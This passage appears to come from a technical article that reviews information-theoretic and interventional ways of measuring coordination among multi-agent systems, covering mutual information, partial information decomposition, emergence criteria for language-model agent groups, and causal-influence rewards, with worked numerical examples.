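Measures that the objective did not directly reward give better evidence. Equality, peace and the number of apples left growing all ended higher with the bonus than without it. The two versions differed only in the bonus, so it very likely caused the improvement, but it is less clear that it did so by making agents coordinate. Cuervo and Alzate point out that maximising mutual information also encourages entropy, and so exploration, which may have helped the agents find a better way to harvest. They did not run a baseline with a larger reward for exploration alone, which would have tested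 this. The bonus may also discourage shooting because an agent that has removed its neighbours has nobody left whose actions can match its own.

### Matching without influence

A high dependence score can also come from something outside the agents. In *When Swarm Intelligence Isn't*, de Leeuw, Livingston and colleagues put fish-like, surface-swimming robots in a circular pool, each programmed to find a light and swim towards it. No robot could detect another, and no objective mentioned the group, but the robots schooled. They coordinated more as the researchers made them pursue the light more strongly. Scoring the robots' headings would probably show a good deal of dependence.

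The light is only part of the explanation. When judges at a student research competition asked about the collisions, de Leeuw (2013) answered that the collisions line the robots up. The light draws the robots into the same part of the pool, where they bump into one another, and a robot going against the flow gets knocked round until it goes with it. The alignment also appeared well after the robots had gathered. The robots therefore affected one another by contact, but they did not choose actions because of what a neighbour did. Neither the light nor the bumping involves one robot helping another, and mutual information does not separate their effects.

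Berg, Schneider and Bailey (2026) give a cleaner example of a common cause in *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI*. They trained twelve neural networks in three groups of four. Each network learned alone to copy its group's fixed rule for turning eight numbers into one of four answers. The networks exchanged no messages, and each was scored only on its own answers. When all received the same numbers, networks in the same group agreed 98.4% of the time. If the four answers were equally common, this would be about 1.86 bits of mutual information out of a possible 2. Two standard clustering methods sorted the answers into exactly three teams, although the networks were not working together.

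Berg and colleagues then measured mutual information between the networks' hidden states, the activity of their inner layers. The three groups appeared again when every network received the same input, but disappeared when each received a separate random input. The best division of the networks into two sets had only 1.01 times as much dependence within the sets as between them.

Giving each agent its own input is therefore a good test for a common cause. Berg and colleagues did not use this test in their main experiments with learning agents, where teammates shared a reward and received the same target signal. Some of the team structure they found there may come from the shared signal, and they acknowledge that mutual information alone cannot distinguish influence from common input.

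The common cause may also be the training schedule. Reinforcement-learning agents usually start by acting at random and explore less over time. Suppose two robots that never meet each choose left or right at random for the first half of training and always go right in the second half. Within either half, their choices are independent. Over the whole record, both go left 12.5% of the time, twice as often as independent choices with the same overall frequencies would predict. The mutual information between their choices is 0.07 bits, all of it due to the shared schedule.

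Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this misleads researchers. Their agents learned a public goods game, in which players decide whether to contribute to a pot that benefits everyone, and each learner had its own reward. They paired learners from separate runs, which could not have influenced each other, and computed transfer entropy, a directed relative of mutual information. It measures how much one agent's last action helps to predict another's next action, beyond what the other's own last action predicts. A common significance test flagged all 2,000 pairs as linked. When they used only the last 4,000 of the 12,000 rounds, after exploration had levelled off, the test flagged 3.05%. In a congestion game, the same restriction reduced false links only from 99.95% to 11.8%, so leaving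 out the exploration phase does not always solve the problem.

### Removing what the agents can see

Another way to deal with a common cause is to hold it constant. Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, score the dependence between two agents' actions at the same moment, given what each of them observes:

$$I(A^i_t;\, A^j_t \mid O^i_t,\, O^j_t)$$

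Here $A^i_t$ is agent $i$'s action at time $t$ and $O^i_t$ is its observation. The formula groups the recorded moments by what the two agents observed, computes the mutual information between their actions within each group, and takes a weighted average. Two robots that follow the same flickering lamp score 1 bit on plain mutual information but 0 here, because each robot's action is fully determined by whether it sees the lamp on the left or the right.

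This correction can also remove real responses. For example, the incoming forager waits whenever it sees another robot leaving the nest. What it sees is enough to predict that it will wait, so the other robot's action adds no information and the pair scores 0. The same holds for any agents that choose separately and act only on their current observations, however closely they watch one another. For such agents, a score above 0 can come only from errors in the estimate. Agents with memory can score above 0 because what they saw earlier may still link their choices.

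Tessera and colleagues applied the score to agents with a shared reward in 37 standard test scenarios, and it exceeded the level of shuffled data in 24. That bar is low, because a scenario counted if just one agent under any of the training methods beat the average shuffled score, which would often happen by chance. Estimates from short records also tend to be too high. The paper's second measure, how well one agent's past predicts another's present action, exceeded the shuffled level in 30 scenarios. In 10 of the 37, only the second measure did so, which suggests that a score for simultaneous actions can miss agents that respond after a delay. Tessera and colleagues add that the score for simultaneous actions cannot distinguish agents that keep to fixed roles from agents that adapt to each other.

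### Helping that scores zero

Agents that respond to a common cause can have high mutual information even if they aren't helping each other at all. Agents that always help can score too low. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either agent's actions, and an agent that always shares has an entropy of 0, so its score with any other agent is 0.

Papadopoulos and Psannis's public goods game had five players: two learners, one that always contributed, one that never did, and one that copied what the majority had done in the previous round. Of the 20 directed pairs of players, 14 included one of the two constant players, and all 14 scored zero. The player that always contributed therefore received the same score as the one that never did.

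Cuervo and Alzate's index has the same problem. If ten agents had learned never to strip a patch and each followed a fixed routine, both the mutual information and the entropy in the index would be 0, so the ratio would be undefined.

Agents that divide a field by habit also score 0. If one apple picker always works the eastern half and another always works the western half, they never get in each other's way, and the apples grow back. But each agent's choice of half is constant, so knowing where one is working adds no information about the other. Cuervo and Alzate accept this, stating that their index is zero for independent actions even when those actions perform well. A score of 0 is reasonable if each picker simply prefers the half nearest its starting point. It is less reasonable if each learned to stay in its own half because the other did the same in return, which would be cooperation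 by the evolutionary definition.

One way to distinguish the two cases is to compute mutual information across training runs instead of within one. The experimenter trains the pair many times from the same starting positions and records which half each agent ends up with. If each picker prefers the nearest half, the result never changes and the score stays at 0. If the pickers divide the halves by responding to each other, the first may take the east in about half of the runs and the west in the rest, while the other always takes the remaining half. The score across runs is then 1 bit, although it is 0 within any single run. This method requires many training runs, since each one contributes a single observation. It also wouldn't help with agents that share in every run, because their behaviour would never vary.

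When mutual information is used as an objective, it is useful that constant behaviour scores 0. In *Wanting to be Understood*, Fernando, Banarse and Osindero (2025) wanted two agents to seek each other out without being given a task. They point out that if each agent earns a reward for moving like the other, both can get the maximum by doing nothing. Rewarding mutual information prevents this, because the actions of two motionless agents carry no information about each other.

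Two agents moved around a circle, and each sensed only whether it was crossing something, which could be the other agent, a "shadow" that moved at a fixed distance from the other agent, or a stationary object. The objective rewarded each agent when its movements carried information about what it sensed next, and when what it had just sensed carried information about its next movements. This rewarded each agent both for influencing the other and for being influenced. With no task reward, the agents came to spend more time crossing each other than crossing the shadows or the objects. Agents rewarded only for curiosity, meaning for finding surprises in situations they expected to be predictable, showed no such preference. More crossings didn't always mean more reward, because the objective favoured systematic exchanges over frequent ones.

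Fernando and colleagues then gave one agent a task reward that depended entirely on the other. Agent 0 gained a point for every step agent 1 spent in the correct half of the circle and lost one for every step agent 1 spent in the wrong half. Only agent 0 knew which half was correct, and agent 1 earned nothing for being in either. Agent 1 did not cooperate until the mutual-information bonus was added. Agent 0 then learned to guide agent 1 to the correct half by interacting with it there, which earned agent 1 its bonus.

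Agent 1's objective did not include agent 0's gain, but agent 0 had a reason to continue the exchange only where it benefited from agent 1's presence. Agent 1 therefore benefited from helping, much as West and colleagues' bacteria do. The guidance worked less well when the bonus rewarded an agent only for influencing the other and not for being influenced. The two agents had trained only with each other, and Fernando and colleagues do not expect the learned behavior to work with a different partner.

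## Scoring what a group carries that no single member does

Some properties of a group show up in none of its members. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor, and each flips a coin to choose the north side or the south side. They pass if they choose different sides and crash if they choose the same one. If you know only one robot's choice, the chance that they pass is still one half, but if you know both choices, you know the outcome. Each choice alone therefore carries 0 bits of information about the outcome, and the two together carry 1 bit. The mutual information between the robots' choices is also 0, because they flipped separate coins.

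### Three equations and four unknowns

In 2010 Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition for such cases. It splits up the information that several sources (here, the robots' choices) carry about a target (whether they pass). Two sources give four parts. Redundant information, $R$, is what you could learn from either source. Unique information, $U_1$ or $U_2$, is what you could learn from only one of them. Synergy, $S$, is what you learn only by knowing both.

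Three ordinary mutual informations constrain the four parts:

$$I(X_1;Y) = R + U_1$$

$$I(X_2;Y) = R + U_2$$

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

In the corridor, the left-hand sides are 0, 0 and 1. If no part can be negative, $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must all be 0, so $S$ is 1 bit. If the robots instead always turn the same way and the target is which way they turned, the left-hand sides are all 1, so $R$ is 1 bit and the other three parts are 0.

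Those two cases have only one solution because they are extreme. Most cases have many, since there are three equations and four unknowns. Take a box that moves only if two robots both push it, where each robot pushes half the time at random. The box moves a quarter of the time, so its entropy is 0.81 bits. If the first robot isn't pushing, the box stays put, and if it is, the box moves half the time. Knowing what one robot does therefore leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average, so each robot carries 0.31 bits about the box, and together they carry all 0.81. The equations then reduce to $S = 0.19 + R$, and $R$ could be anything from 0 to 0.31.

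Choosing a redundancy measure supplies the missing fourth equation. A popular choice, minimum mutual information, sets $R$ to the smaller of $I(X_1;Y)$ and $I(X_2;Y)$. For the box, that makes $R$ 0.31 bits and the synergy 0.5 bits. Someone who thinks that independent robots can have nothing in common would set $R$ to 0, which lowers the synergy to 0.19 bits. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) treats the same case with a measure that defines synergy directly, as the most a signal could reveal about the target while revealing nothing about either source alone. The best such signal here is whether the two robots did the same thing, and it reveals 0.31 bits. The largest of the three synergy values is more than twice the smallest, though all three come from the same data.

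### Predicting the group's own future

In *Reconciling emergences*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) use the group's next state as the target, so a researcher can score a swarm that has no task. They call a group signal, such as a swarm's average heading, emergent if it predicts something about the group's future that no single member predicts. They prove that a group can have an emergent signal if and only if its members carry synergy about their joint next state. The amount of that synergy is the group's emergence capacity.

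One of their examples is a set of on-off parts whose parity tends to persist. For instance, ten robots might each be in one of two rooms and reshuffle at every step, while whether the number in the first room is even or odd tends to stay the same. Knowing the positions of all ten robots doesn't help predict where any one of them will go next, but the current parity does help predict the next parity. If parity persists 90% of the time, its current value carries 0.53 bits about its next value. This counts as emergence under the formal definition, even though it need not help anyone.

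*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) turned this theory into three tests for groups of agents. The emergence capacity test computes, for each pair of agents, the synergy that their current states carry about their joint next state, then takes the median over all pairs. It needs no group signal, but it misses synergy that arises only among three or more agents.

The practical criterion, which comes from Rosas and colleagues, needs a group signal $V$:

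$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_{k=1}^{n} I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

The score is how well the signal predicts its own next value, minus the sum of how well each of the $n$ members predicts that value alone. A positive score guarantees that the signal is emergent, whichever redundancy measure is used. Researchers have also used the criterion as a training objective.

A negative score settles nothing. Suppose ten agents make the same binary choice at every step and all switch together, left, right, left, right, for as long as the record lasts. Any agent's current choice tells you the group's next one. The group signal therefore carries 1 bit about its own future, and so does each of the ten agents:

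$$\Psi = 1 - 10 \times 1 = -9 \text{ bits}$$

Yet every pair of agents has 1 bit of mutual information, the maximum for a binary choice. This perfectly matched group gets the lowest possible score on the practical criterion because the sum subtracts the same bit ten times.

The same thing happens in realistic flocks. Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, simulated ten "boids", which have no objective and follow fixed rules for staying near the flock, avoiding the nearest neighbour and lining up. When the boids did not avoid one another, they circled rigidly and scored −1.39. Six groups of ten real fish schooling in a tank scored about 0 on average. Sas and colleagues then added back the information that all members share, which the criterion had subtracted $n$ times instead of once. This raised the score to 0.66 for the boids and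 0.98 for the fish. The same correction takes the lockstep agents from −9 to 0, which is correct because any one of them carries all the group's information.

The criterion's main advantage is that it holds whichever redundancy measure is chosen, as *Greater than the parts* (2021) explains. The correction loses this advantage because it requires choosing a measure. It can also change the ranking of flocks. The rigid circle scored far below a looser flock that looked more like real birds when no correction was applied, but above it when every order of correction was applied.

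Riedl's triplet test asks whether a third agent adds anything. It computes $I_3$, the information that three agents jointly carry about the next value of the group signal, and subtracts the information carried by the best pair among them:

$$G_3 = I_3 - \max(I_{12}, I_{13}, I_{23})$$

For three agents in lockstep, $I_3$ is 1 bit and $G_3$ is 0, because one agent alone already gives the full bit. If the three agents instead choose by coin flip, and the next group signal depends on whether an odd number of them chose left, $I_3$ and $G_3$ are both 1 bit.

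### Ten language-model agents and a hidden number

Riedl applied the tests to ten agents running GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI. In every round, each agent guessed a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many others were playing. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

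Agents that all use the same strategy do badly in this game. Suppose the target is 237 and all ten agents search by halving the range. They end up guessing 23 each, which totals 230, and then 24 each, which totals 240. They can alternate between the two forever, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. The group wins only if their guesses are not all the same, for example if three guess 23 and seven guess 24.

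Each of the three prompt conditions had 200 groups. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. The persona prompt also gave each agent a character with a name, a job and a personality. The third prompt kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess.

All three prompts gave these agents a cooperative goal: "Your goal is to help your group sum to the mystery number." The agents weren't trained on the game, so they had no reward in the technical sense, but the instruction served the same purpose as a shared reward. The third prompt also told each agent to adapt its guess "to complement the group". The experiment can therefore show whether agents that share a goal work out a division of labour that nobody assigned them, but not that cooperation arises without a cooperative goal.

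Riedl recorded how far each guess was from an equal share of the target, sorted these deviations into high and low bins, and used the group's total error as the group signal. Scores computed from short records tend to be too high or too low by chance, so Riedl compared them with two kinds of shuffled data. The row shuffle randomly reassigns each round's ten guesses among the agents. This preserves the group's total but destroys stable roles, such as an agent always guessing low. The column shuffle changes the timing. In the main text, it keeps each agent's own behaviour over time and breaks the timing between agents. In the appendix, it cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all ten agents at once.

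The table shows the test results. Except in the second row, the figures are p-values for whether scores exceeded their baseline, so a small number means they did.

| | Plain | Persona | Persona, thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical criterion | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Groups with significant emergence capacity | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Emergence capacity, three bins, time trends removed | 0.0004 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.991 |
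| Emergence capacity, three bins, halving strategy removed | 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.025 |
| Information from three agents, $I_3$ | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The plain groups scored well on the practical criterion, but any three of their agents together gave little information about how the group's error would change next. $I_3$ was high only in groups whose agents had been told to think about the others. $G_3$ was about 0 in those groups, so the best pair gave about as much information as all three agents together. Riedl concludes that these agents aligned in pairs and did not form larger coalitions. They also differed from one another more consistently than agents in the other conditions. Which personas a group received made no measurable difference.

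The emergence capacity results are fragile. The third and fourth rows use the same guesses, both sorted into three bins instead of two, and differ only in what Riedl removed first. Removing a steady drift in each agent's guesses leaves synergy in only the first two conditions, while removing what a simple halving strategy would have done leaves it only in the third. Riedl reasonably prefers the halving baseline because it is specific to the game, but the plain groups show no emergence capacity on this stricter test.

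Telling agents to think about one another changed how they coordinated, but success rates did not differ significantly across the three conditions. Riedl then used a regression to predict a group's success from its synergy, its redundancy and their product, controlling for the prompt and the difficulty of the target. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but their product did, with a coefficient of 0.24 ($p = 0.014$). Since $e^{0.24}$ is about 1.27, each extra unit of redundancy multiplies the odds ratio for synergy by 1.27. Riedl interprets this to mean that a group needs agents that work toward the same goal and also do different things, which is what the game rewards.

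The result is suggestive but not strong. Winning groups stop early and leave shorter records, so Riedl used only the first ten rounds, and about 23% of the groups had finished before then. Riedl reweighted the remaining groups to compensate. Riedl did not randomise synergy or redundancy, so something else about a group could have raised both of them and success. Riedl also tested whether the third prompt raised success by increasing synergy. The estimated effect was 3.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval that just reached zero ($p = 0.053$).

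Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per condition.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, plain | 11% | 53% | 60% | 51% |
| Success, persona | 14% | 59% | 75% | 71% |
| Success, thinking about others | 5.5% | 61% | 71% | 58% |
| Practical criterion, pooled p-value | 1.000 | 0.015 | 0.662 | 0.0002 |

Gemini's groups won most often, but their pooled result on the practical criterion was far from significant. When Riedl instead subtracted the shuffled scores and tested whether the difference exceeded zero, the Gemini groups passed easily in two of the three conditions. Groups using the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed the game because they kept swinging between too high and too low, but their pooled result still passed the emergence capacity test. When a Qwen3 agent learned that 8 was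 too low and 9 was too high, it sometimes reasoned in circles without answering because it didn't consider that the others had changed their guesses. Riedl had to add a prompt instruction to repeat the last guess if agents kept reconsidering.

### How 3.5% of groups can add up to a significant result

For each GPT-4.1 group, Riedl calculated a p-value, the share of shuffled records that scored at least as high as the real one. On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of groups (roughly 21 of 600) had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% (30 groups) expected by chance. Yet the pooled p-value for all the groups was below $10^{-16}$.

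Both figures can be right. Riedl pooled the groups with Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of all $k$ p-values:

$$F = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln p_i$$

If there is no effect in any of 600 groups, $F$ should be about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group instead had a p-value of 0.2, none would be significant on its own, but $F$ would be 1,931, about fifteen standard deviations too high. Together, these weak results in the same direction would be strong evidence of an effect.

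The 21 significant groups could not have produced the result alone. If all 21 had a p-value of 0.001, about the smallest that 1,000 shuffles can give, and the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1, $F$ would be about 1,265, well within chance. Many of the other groups must have had fairly low p-values above 0.05.

One explanation is that most groups have a small real effect, which a single short game is too noisy to reveal. The typical scores are consistent with this. After Riedl removed time trends and subtracted the shuffled scores, the median group scored 0.07, and at least a quarter scored below zero. The other explanation is that the shuffled data are a slightly wrong baseline. If shuffling lowers the score a little for reasons unrelated to coordination, every group's p-value shifts down a little, and combining the p-values with Fisher's method gives overwhelming significance.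 A pooled p-value of $10^{-16}$ rules out chance, but it doesn't distinguish a small effect from a small bias.

Subtracting the shuffled score also weakens what a positive result means. A corrected score above zero means that a group did better than its own shuffled records. It doesn't carry the guarantee that Rosas and colleagues proved, which applies when the criterion itself is above zero. The subtraction can be large. The practical criterion can't exceed the entropy of the group signal, which is about 1 bit with two bins, so the group with the highest corrected score, 4.9, must have had shuffled records that typically scored close to −4 or lower.

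The practical criterion gives good evidence that the groups' guesses had some structure over time that shuffling destroys. It doesn't support calling any particular group emergent, so a designer would learn little from it about whether one swarm is coordinating.

### Synergy about an outcome that matters

A year later, Riedl and Rosas proposed a stricter rule for claims of emergence in AI. They argue that a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about task-relevant outcomes. This would exclude many curious behaviours, including the dance of the three robots that Sperati and colleagues evolved to dance together. The robots may well carry synergistic information about their own next step, but their dance had no task-relevant outcome.

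The rule does make the measure depend on a task, since someone has to name an outcome before anything can be scored. The designer of a swarm with a task-free objective has deliberately named none. Riedl and Rosas also apply the rule inconsistently. Two of the three tests they recommend, emergence capacity and a test of whether a group signal has unique information about the group's future, concern only future states and need no task. In Riedl's game, the task enters through the group signal, which is the distance from a number that none of the agents knows. Riedl checked the results with a group signal computed from the guesses alone, and that version would suit a swarm without a task.

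The rule brings back the choice of outcome, but it doesn't measure how well the group does. When the two robots in the corridor flip coins to choose sides, they crash half the time, and their choices carry 1 bit of synergy about whether they pass. If they then learn to take opposite sides at every meeting, they always pass. The outcome no longer varies, so their choices can't carry information about it, and the synergy falls to 0 even though the robots now coordinate perfectly. Synergy, like plain mutual information, also doesn't depend on whether an outcome is good or bad.

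A second gap is that synergy about an outcome can be high even when the agents don't adjust to one another. The coin-flipping robots score the full bit without sensing each other, because passing in the corridor depends on both of their choices. High synergy shows that the task combines the agents' actions, but it doesn't show that one agent benefits another, which both the evolutionary and the outcome definitions of cooperation require in some form.

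Riedl and Rosas acknowledge several of these limits. They say the theory does not fix the parts, the target, the timescale or the redundancy measure, and they ask researchers to report at least one alternative for each. They also ask for evidence that a score comes from interaction rather than shared cues, and they warn that synergy in behaviour does not establish a synergistic mechanism. With those conditions, the rule is sensible for its intended use of testing claims that a team can do something its members can't. The version that uses the group's own future is better for finding unrequested cooperation in a swarm, as long as a separate measure shows who gains.

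### Simpler scores and the critics of the decomposition

The decomposition quickly becomes unmanageable as groups grow. Two sources give three equations and four unknowns. Three sources give 7 equations and 18 unknowns, and five sources give 31 equations and 7,579 unknowns. Researchers with larger groups therefore use summaries. One is O-information, which needs only entropies and no redundancy measure:

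$$\Omega = (n-2)\,H(X_1,\dots,X_n) + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[H(X_i) - H(X_{-i})\right]$$

Here $X_{-i}$ means all the variables except the $i$th. The value is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. The ten agents in lockstep score +8. The corridor, treated as three variables (two choices and the outcome), scores −1.

O-information gives only the balance between redundancy and synergy, however. Take a group of six in which three agents move in lockstep and the other three have the structure of the corridor. The first three score +1 and the others −1, so the group scores 0, the same as six agents that ignore one another. Riedl and Rosas accept that such summaries, and even plain mutual information, are often good enough in practice. They defend the decomposition on the grounds that it supplies the vocabulary to describe what a simpler score has mixed together, a modest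 claim that is easier to defend than any particular number of bits.

Critics focus on how the numbers are calculated. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, count at least 19 rival approaches, with no consensus on the best. One long-running dispute concerns two independent coin flips whose target is the pair of results. Williams and Beer's original measure assigns the flips 1 bit of redundancy despite their independence, and the equations then require 1 bit of synergy as well.

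This affects Riedl's emergence capacity test, because its target is also the next states of both agents together. Suppose two agents never interact, and each repeats its last choice 90% of the time. Each agent's current state carries 0.53 bits about the joint next state, and together the two carry 1.06. Williams and Beer's measure, which Riedl used in the main analysis, gives 0.53 bits of redundancy and therefore 0.53 bits of synergy. Minimum mutual information, which Riedl used as a check, gives the same result.

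Shuffling may not remove this false synergy. The column shuffle in Riedl's appendix reorders blocks of two rounds, which breaks half of the links between one round and the next, including those that come from each agent's own habits. On a long record, the two independent agents would score about 0.14 bits after shuffling, so about 0.39 bits would remain after the correction and look like coordination. Shifting each agent's record separately would keep the habits and avoid most of the problem. The remaining false synergy may partly explain why the plain and persona groups passed against the shuffled data but failed once Riedl removed the halving strategy.

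Other critics argue that no redundancy measure could repair the method. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025), in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition*, prove that three properties of ordinary information can't all hold for its parts:

- No part is negative.
- Renaming the outcomes, such as calling north 0 and south 1, changes nothing.
- The information about two targets equals the information about the first plus the information about the second once the first is known.

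Ordinary mutual information has all three properties, so anyone who uses the decomposition has to decide which one to give up.

With three or more sources, the parts may not add up to the total information. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that two systems can agree on every part and still differ in their total information. *The Whole Is Less than the Sum of Parts* (2025) points out that synergies can add up to more information than the system contains. In the corridor, for example, any two of the three variables determine the third, but no single one gives any information about another. Each pair therefore has 1 bit of synergy about the third variable. These synergies add up to 3 bits, but the system's entropy is only 2 bits, because two coin flips determine all three variables.

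Riedl's emergence capacity test works on pairs, so it avoids the failures that need three sources, but the dispute about redundancy still applies to it. None of these objections apply to the practical criterion and the triplet test, which use only ordinary mutual information. Their weaknesses are the ones that showed up in the lockstep agents and the shuffled guesses.

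## Changing one agent to see whether the others respond

The scores for dependence and synergy come from records of what agents did, and one record can fit several explanations. Suppose robots A and B turn left and right in step under a flickering lamp. Both may be following the lamp, or A may be following the lamp while B follows A. The record is the same either way, so no calculation on it can distinguish the two cases.

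An experimenter can tell whether robot B is following robot A or the lamp by disconnecting A from the lamp and steering it with coin flips. If B follows the lamp, it will match A only about half the time. If B follows A, it will match A every time. Nothing the robots can sense affects the coin, so any link between the coin and B's turns must run through A.

Changing an agent can also reveal a response that is hidden when the dependence score is corrected for shared observations. If a forager waits whenever it sees a robot leave the nest, its score is 0 after correcting for what it saw. But if the experimenter sends a robot out at random moments, and the forager waits at those moments but rarely at others, the forager is responding to the robot.

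### How to run the test

1. Stop all learning, so that the agents' behaviour doesn't drift during the test.
2. Choose one agent and replace its behaviour with something unrelated to the task, such as coin flips or a fixed pattern of movement.
3. Keep the other agents' rules, the starting positions and the surroundings the same, and let the run play out.
4. Compare the other agents' behaviour with their behaviour in runs that include the original agent.

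The run has to continue after the change because one agent's response may set off others. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an altered action changes the history that later decisions depend on. A researcher who changes one choice without regenerating what follows may therefore miss the effect on the group. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes C3, a method that keeps the history up to a decision, samples other messages or actions for one agent, and measures whether the group still reaches its goal.

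Rerunning the real system can take a lot of resources. *MACIE* (2025) instead overrides one agent's actions inside a learned causal model of the group, which predicts how the others would react. The result is only as accurate as the model, and a model learned from records may contain the same confusion between correlation and influence that the test is meant to remove.

### Three predators and a double pendulum

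In 2018, Barton and colleagues ran this kind of test on three predators chasing a prey with 33% higher acceleration and a 25% higher top speed. All three received the same fixed reward whenever any of them touched the prey. The predators scored highly with almost no detectable influence on one another.

Barton and colleagues compared three kinds of predator. "Chasers" accelerated straight towards the prey and could not coordinate. "Spring" predators also headed for the prey, but simulated springs tied their positions and velocities together. The third kind learned with MADDPG, a method that gives each agent information about every agent's state and actions during training. The prey learned in all three conditions. After 100,000 training episodes, Barton and colleagues recorded ten test episodes of 2,000 steps for each condition, with learning switched off.

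Predators that pursue the same prey have related paths even if they ignore one another. To remove the prey as a common cause, Barton and colleagues made one predator move like a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the end of another. That predator no longer pursued the prey, so if its motion affected the other predators' paths, that would be evidence that they responded to it.

They looked for such traces with convergent cross mapping, a method that George Sugihara and colleagues proposed in 2012. It works backwards, by estimating the cause from the effect. *Parallelizing Convergent Cross Mapping Using Apache Spark* (2019) gives the example of lynx that feed on hares. A steep fall in the number of lynx tells you that hares have become scarce, so the lynx record carries information about the hares. For the predators, the method goes as follows:

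1. Describe each moment of an unmodified predator's path by its position then and at several earlier moments.
2. For any one moment, find the other moments with the most similar recent history.
3. Look up where the pendulum predator was at those moments, and average the positions, giving closer matches more weight. This is the estimate of where the pendulum predator is now.
4. Correlate the estimates with the pendulum predator's real positions.
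5. Repeat with more and more of the record.

If the pendulum predator affects the other one, the correlation rises as a longer record provides closer matches, then levels off. This levelling off is the "convergence" in the method's name. *Causal Discovery in Symmetric Dynamic Systems with Convergent Cross Mapping* (2025) explains that the method can mistake one-way influence for two-way influence in symmetric systems. That matters less here because the pendulum predator followed its own physics whatever the others did.

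| Predators | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Effect of the pendulum predator on the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chasers | 1.85 | 0.66 | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Springs | 4.29 | 0.92 | Strong |
| Trained | 13.70 | 2.57 | Slightly above the Chasers |

Barton and colleagues call the reward scale logarithmic, but they say that the trained predators earned roughly ten times as much as the others. The figures are consistent with that claim only if they are ordinary averages, in which case the trained predators earned 7.4 times as much as the Chasers and 3.2 times as much as the Springs.

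The Spring condition is the most useful part of the design because it shows that the method can detect coupling. It also shows that coupling need not help the predators. The springs made the other predators respond to a teammate that had given up hunting, but even with all three hunting, the Spring predators earned less than a third as much as the trained ones.

The evidence that the trained predators ignored one another is weaker. Barton and colleagues studied one task with ten test episodes per condition, and they describe the trained predators' effect as too weak to support strong conclusions. The Springs pulled on one another at every step, but a trained predator might respond only occasionally, such as when a teammate is about to cut off the prey. A test that works well for constant influence could miss these occasional responses.

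The pendulum may also have been too strange to draw a response, since the trained predators had learned alongside teammates that hunted. *Thought Branches* (2025) found something similar in the reasoning of single language models. Replacing a sentence with one written by a researcher had little effect on the model's decision, while replacing it with one the same model had generated in that context had much larger effects. For the predators, a better replacement might be a trained predator's movements from a different episode, which would look like hunting but be unrelated to the current prey.

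### Causal influence as a reward

Software agents offer a cheaper test, because a researcher can compute what an agent would have done. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defined the causal influence of agent $k$ at time $t$ as

$$c_t^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\,p(a_t^j \mid a_t^k, s_t^j)\;\|\;p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j)\,\right]$$

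Here $a_t^k$ is $k$'s action and $s_t^j$ is what agent $j$ observes. The first term is $j$'s policy, the probabilities with which it chooses its actions, given what $k$ really did. The second is $j$'s policy averaged over the actions that $k$ could have taken, each weighted by its probability:

$$p(a_t^j \mid s_t^j) = \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a_t^j \mid \tilde a^k, s_t^j)\,p(\tilde a^k \mid s_t^j)$$

$D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the first set of probabilities differs from the second. It is never negative, and it is 0 if $k$'s action makes no difference.

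For example, suppose $k$ opens or shuts a door with equal chance. If $k$ opens it, $j$ sets off towards the door with probability 0.9, and if $k$ shuts it, with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so opening the door has an influence of

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

Jaques and colleagues prove that the average influence equals the mutual information between the actions of agents $k$ and $j$ in a given situation. Only $k$'s action varies, while $j$'s observations and memory stay fixed, so a lamp that both agents can see does not add to the measured influence.

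They then added influence to each agent's reward, making it $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the agent's reward from the game, $c$ is its influence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Groups of five played two social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if none does. *Harvest* is a version of the commons game. In *Cleanup*, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while it cleans.

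In the basic version, some agents chose first and the others could see their choices. The second version rewarded agents for influencing others through messages. In the third, each agent learned to predict the others' actions and used those predictions to calculate its own influence.

| Final group reward | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal earnings (earlier method) | 275 | 750 |
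| Influence, basic | 190 | 1073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence from each agent's own predictions | 392 | 588 |

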